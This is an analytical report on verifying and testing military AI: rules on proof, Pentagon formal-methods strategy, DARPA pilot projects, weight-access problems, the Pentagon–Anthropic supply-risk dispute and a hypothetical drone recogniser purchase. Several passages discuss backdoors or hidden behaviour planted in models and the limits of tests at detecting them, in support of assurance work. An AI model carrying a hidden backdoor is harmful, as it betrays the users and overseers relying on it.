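Nobody is required to follow the 22 practices in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, because no government issued them. The document looks official but names no issuing body. The same practices appear in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which attributes them to a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts who worked on them for nearly two years in an unofficial dialogue between academics.

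The practices call for test data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, and for new checks before a system moves to a different environment. They also call for red teams to attack the assumptions behind a system's design. The group wants states to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with military AI, which is almost the opposite of Hegseth's strategy.

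Formal proof doesn't appear in the guideline, but one practice comes close to requiring a specification. Where generative AI is used for critical decision support or weapon control, its errors must stay within "negligible limits", and developers must state those limits clearly. The guideline relies on testing to show that a system stays within them.

### The place of proof in each rule

| Rule | Standing in December 2026 | Main evidence | Formal proof |
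|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with a revision ordered | Tests and two senior reviews | Not required |
| Pentagon's testing guidebook | Guidance | Tests and analysis | Recommended as a complement to tests |
| US defence act for 2026 | Law | Assessments under a framework due in June 2027 | Not required, but the framework could include it |
| House text for the 2027 act | Earlier version of the bill | Tests in proportion to risk | Not required |
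| Coons-Reed bill, basis of the Senate committee's text | Proposal | Realistic tests and official reviews, valid for three years | Not required |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Proposal | Companies' reports and certifications | Not required |
| Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted software | In force | Human review and security tests | Not required |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | In force for civilian agencies | Tests and an impact assessment | Unmentioned |
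| UK's JSP 936 | In force | Checks throughout a system's life | Not required |
| NATO's AI strategy | Policy | A common approach to TEVV | Not required |
| EU AI Act | In force, with military uses exempt | Appropriate accuracy and robustness for high-risk uses | Not required |
| DO-178C and its supplement | In use for ordinary flight software | Tests and reviews against requirements | Accepted in place of some tests |
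| EASA's concept papers | Guidance | Learning assurance | Accepted as one possible source of evidence |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Verification of the model and of its installed version | Not required |
| Model practices from the expert dialogue | Unofficial | Realistic, repeated tests | Unmentioned |
| Common Criteria, highest level | In use for security products | Formal security model and design | Required |

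## What stands in the way in practice?

Few military programmes use formal verification tools, although DARPA has funded them since 2012 and no rule stops a programme from asking for proofs. In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the defence secretary to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods from research into production across the department. The directive appears in Senate Report 119-39, which accompanied the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee was worried about cyberattacks and noted that these methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities".

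### Four barriers and five levels

Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, has since presented a draft of that strategy. In *Provable Security*, Shull (2026) names four barriers. Integration is difficult because proof tools need special set-up and verification experts have to work closely with developers. Too few people in government or industry have the expertise. Managers believe the methods cost too much and take too long. And no clear policy recognises or rewards programmes that adopt the methods.

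Shull calls the belief about cost a misconception, but the department can't yet show that it is one. A 2025 assessment of a real purchase that used formal methods found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but the briefing gives no figures. Shull still lists measuring cost-effectiveness against other ways of securing software as work to be done. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, expects a slightly higher investment at the start to "practically eliminate" debugging later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. A programme manager who has to fund that investment this year may want evidence of the savings first.

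AI-written proofs weaken the cost objection to verifying ordinary code, as Claude's work on 123 libraries showed. They help much less with neural networks, because network verifiers already run without human labour.

More than 80 programmes have adopted a policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year. To keep proofs up to date with these releases, proof tools must also run automatically whenever developers change the code. Shull proposes five levels of rigour so that programmes can start small, each with a deliverable that can be required of a contractor. The right-hand column applies these levels to the drone.

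| Level | What the contractor delivers | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture description, extracted automatically from the system | A map showing every program that can send data to the flight software |
| 2 | Descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface | Radio commands of at most 64 bytes, pictures of 224 by 224 pixels |
| 3 | Certificate of memory safety, for each module and the whole | No message makes the software write outside its own memory |
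| 4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties | The flight software obeys a stop command in every state |
| 5 | Specification of correct function, with proofs of security against a defined threat | The drone rejects forged commands even if an attacker controls the recogniser |

Shull wrote the levels for ordinary software, and they are a sensible way to buy it, but they don't address trained models. At level 2, "224 by 224 pixels, each colour value from 0 to 255" completely describes a valid picture, but pure static also fits that description. Local robustness could count as a stated property at level 4, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to deliver the weights or training data. Level 5 would need a definition of correct labelling, which nobody has. A drone could therefore hold a level 3 certificate even if its recogniser labelled every bus as a tank.

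Shull marked the strategy "pre-decisional" and was still asking industry for comments in May.

### What the pilot projects can show

The best evidence on cost should come from DARPA's capstones, which are pilot projects on military systems. DARPA and the services pay for the projects jointly. The *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* gives each project about 24 months to measure how much resilience the methods add and the money, time and expertise they take. The Air Force is going first, with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Projects with the Army, the Navy and a team from NASA and the Space Force are to follow, and Shull expects the capstones to run until 2028. Mills and colleagues describe the successes so far as "disparate, small-scale" and say the Army may apply the methods to an entire acquisition line instead of a single platform.

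Engineers on the Reaper project will run the tools on past versions of the drone's software, from the user interface to the flight-control commands. Old versions suit a comparison because they have already undergone conventional testing. But the people running the comparison evidently expect a particular result, since Oren Edwards, the chief engineer of the Air Force division responsible, said at the launch that the work will demonstrate that the new tools find flaws better than conventional testing.

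A smaller set of projects, the Accelerator, has a better design. A red team attacks a military system, engineers apply formal methods to it, and a red team attacks again. GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* gives a December 2025 start date for these 18-month projects, so the results should arrive around the middle of 2027. The second attack may be less successful simply because engineers have spent 18 months repairing the system. To tell how much formal methods contributed, DARPA would need another team to spend the same money on conventional repairs to a similar system, and its published plan doesn't mention such a comparison.

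The methods may save the most time during approval. MeriTalk reports that some upgrades to old military systems take more than a year to pass security and performance checks. The capstones aim partly to shorten the process by which an official authorises software for use. If a proof of memory safety cut even three months from that year, a manager would have a reason to pay for it besides better security.

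### A verifier needs two secrets

To prove something about the drone's recogniser, a verifier needs its weights and specification, but the supplier guards the weights and the military may classify the specification.

Lack of access to a model's weights hinders verification most for products such as a recogniser that is small enough to verify but is sold to many customers. A buyer who commissions a network can require the weights in the contract, so Levy and Perl overstate the problem for such networks when they call the need for weights an "insurmountable barrier" to verifying commercial models. Their description is close to true for large language models, but no verifier can prove much about those even with the weights.

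Test teams often have to work without access to a model's internals. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, explains that assessors typically receive documentation and the finished system. It recommends also giving them the training and evaluation data, the learning algorithm, and the decisions about how to process raw data before it reaches the model. Ideally, assessors would retrain the model themselves.

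The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI in August 2025. Within five months, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the dispute revealed a conflicted strategy for acquiring those rights.

The specification can be just as sensitive. The photographs may come from reconnaissance flights, and an enemy who read a list of camouflage patterns that the drone must see through would learn which patterns the military knows about. The supplier's engineers therefore need clearance to read the specification, and clearance is slow. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

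Several arrangements could bring the two secrets together:

- *Escrow.* A neutral party holds the weights and lets a government team run a verifier on them under agreed conditions.
- *On-site verification.* The government team takes the specification to the supplier's premises, or the supplier takes the weights to a cleared government facility. Only the results leave the room.
- *Confidential computing.* A processor receives both secrets in encrypted form, runs the verifier and signs the result, so neither side has to show the other anything.

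The verification result must be released with a fingerprint of the weights file, or the buyer can't check that the drone carries the network that was verified. A written-out proof would not remove the need for access to the weights, because the program that checks the proof also needs them. The supplier needs counterexamples to repair the network, but these are awkward to share because each one is a slightly altered copy of a classified photograph.

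The government can at least hide how large a change it needs the proof to cover. A proof for changes of five brightness levels also covers changes of four, so the supplier can search for the largest provable change between zero and ten levels with at most four runs per photograph. The government then compares the results with its secret requirement. This doesn't help if the photographs are also secret.

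All of this is technically feasible for small networks, but there seems to be no published case of a military buyer verifying a supplier's weights in any of these ways. Without the weights, the buyer can only sample the model's answers, which is what Levy and Perl recommend.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over contract terms turned dependence on a supplier into a question of national security. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, partly because it believed Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On 27 February President Trump told every federal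 agency to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical argument for this in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box that might contain backdoors.

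Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the law that covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a proper chance to respond, and had not met the law's conditions. She also found the technical argument unsupported. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

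On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement security act with a wider definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act targets subversion and deceit, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

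The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. But the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, while the majority found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

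Opinion outside the courts is also divided. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical model. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling exposes any supplier with restrictive terms to the same treatment. If suppliers share that fear, they may become more reluctant to hand over weights, though there is no evidence of this yet.

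The two rulings are compatible on the facts that matter for verification. The delivered model stays as it is, and the supplier's influence is over the next version. Cloud companies and the Pentagon already test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. Lin observed that the government's record contains no explanation of why these tests would miss drift or hidden biases. Tests can miss a planted backdoor, but that is true for every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes two of the appeals judges, one of whom called the model "unpredictable" in May and the other "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would also apply to a competitor's model.

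Formal verification could not have settled the dispute. No verifier can prove that a model of that size has no hidden behaviour, and the two sides disagreed about what the department is allowed to do with Claude, which isn't a property of the weights.

### When the next version arrives

For a recogniser small enough to verify, proofs could partly address the appeals court's worry about the next version. The old proof doesn't cover an updated model, but the buyer can run the verifier again. Suppose the specification covers 500 photographs and each proof takes 18 minutes, about as long as the slowest proofs for VGG-16. One machine would finish in 150 hours and ten machines in 15. Both times are well within the 30 days in which Hegseth wants new commercial models in service.

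It is less clear how to act on the results. Suppose the old version had proofs for 330 of the 500 photographs, and the new one has proofs for 310 but makes fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures. Somebody has to decide whether 20 fewer proofs should delay a more accurate model, and no rule sets a threshold.

Contract clauses can at least make sure that the question comes up. A buyer could require the supplier to announce every update, deliver the new file with its fingerprint, and help rerun the proofs. The buyer could also insist on keeping the old version until the new one passes. Because delivered weights don't change, this would protect the drone if the supplier suddenly withdrew, though the old recogniser would slowly become outdated as new vehicles appeared. Clauses also have limits, as the Pentagon and Anthropic had a signed contract and fell out over its clauses.

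### An owner for the specification

Shull's briefing leaves open how the government would describe the requirements for a security upgrade to an existing system, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded. If the department can't yet answer that for ordinary software, it will find a recogniser harder still, because knowledge of what the recogniser must do is spread across several groups. Operators know which vehicles they expect to meet but don't write formulas. The supplier knows the network but may never learn how the military uses it. Anthropic, for example, can't see the prompts that the Pentagon sends to Claude. The drone maker knows the interfaces, and the testers usually join last.

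Having the testers write the specification would be convenient but unwise, because they would then be assessing their own work. Smith and colleagues want assessors to be independent of both the developers and the military unit that needs the system, so that nobody can threaten the assessors' careers over an unwelcome finding. The programme office is the natural owner of the specification, since it already answers for the other requirements, but it would need somebody who can translate a requirement such as "works in bad light" into a mathematical inequality.

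People qualified to assess military AI are scarce. Smith and colleagues propose staffing an assessment with specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it, who must also understand the military task. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office is short of staff, and its operational testers may lose much of their budget. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposes regional test hubs and a national repository of test facilities, including those of universities and companies. This could help teams that lack computers or a test range, but it would not address the shortage of people.

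Fewer experts may be needed than it seems. If each of 80 programmes had a specification of 2,000 lines, one person reading 100 lines an hour could read them all in 1,600 hours, or about a year. Deciding what those lines should contain would take far longer. The Pentagon's answer is a best-practice guide based on the capstones and tools that ordinary developers can use, but a programme office would still have to work out what its drone must recognise.

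### Buying the drone's recogniser

A hypothetical purchase shows how these obstacles combine. An army programme office orders drones from a manufacturer, which buys the image recogniser from a smaller company. The office wants proof that the recogniser's labels for 500 photographs stay the same under changes of up to two brightness levels, and that the surrounding software is memory safe.

| Artefact | Who must deliver it | Obstacle today |
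|---|---|---|
| Specification, including the photographs | Programme office, with operators | No clear owner, and the photographs may be classified |
| Weights, training data and test data | Recogniser's supplier | The supplier may refuse |
| Rounded and compiled network, with its fingerprint | Drone manufacturer | It differs from the network that the supplier checked |
| Architecture map, input descriptions and memory-safety certificate | Drone manufacturer | Tools exist, but no policy asks for these |
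| Proofs, counterexamples and a list of open cases | Independent test team | Too few experts |
| Decision on whether the results are good enough | Approving officials | No agreed threshold |

The purchase would probably stall before anyone started a verifier. If the supplier's engineers need to see the photographs and their clearance takes as long as Anthropic's did, a supplier that releases a new version every month will have replaced the recogniser 18 times by then. The office could avoid this by running the verifier in its own facility, but it would need the weights, and the manufacturer's contract with the supplier may allow the manufacturer only to run the network, not to give the weights to the government. The best time to settle this is before the manufacturer chooses a supplier, while several companies still want the order, because afterwards the winner can set its own price.

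Suppose the office gets the weights. The test team needs the rounded network, so the manufacturer has to finish the conversion first. If the recogniser did as well as the better of the two certified CIFAR-10 networks for changes of two levels, the team would report roughly this:

- 330 photographs with a correct label and a proof,
- 82 with a wrong label before anyone changes a pixel,
- 55 with a correct label and a counterexample,
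- 33 on which the verifier ran out of time.

An ordinary commercial recogniser, which is not trained to be provable, could do much worse on full-size pictures. The supplier could use the 55 counterexamples for retraining, but that would produce new weights, and the test team would have to start again.

The approving officials would then have a proof for two thirds of the photographs and no basis for judging whether that is enough. They could reasonably reject the recogniser for its 82 wrong labels alone, which an ordinary test would have found in an afternoon. They could also accept it for a drone whose operator confirms every target, and treat the 33 open cases as unproved.

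The rest of the order is easier to deliver because the architecture map, the input descriptions and the proof of memory safety for the radio and flight software don't depend on the recogniser's weights or on classified photographs. The manufacturer could deliver them while the argument over the recogniser continues, if the programme office put them in the contract.
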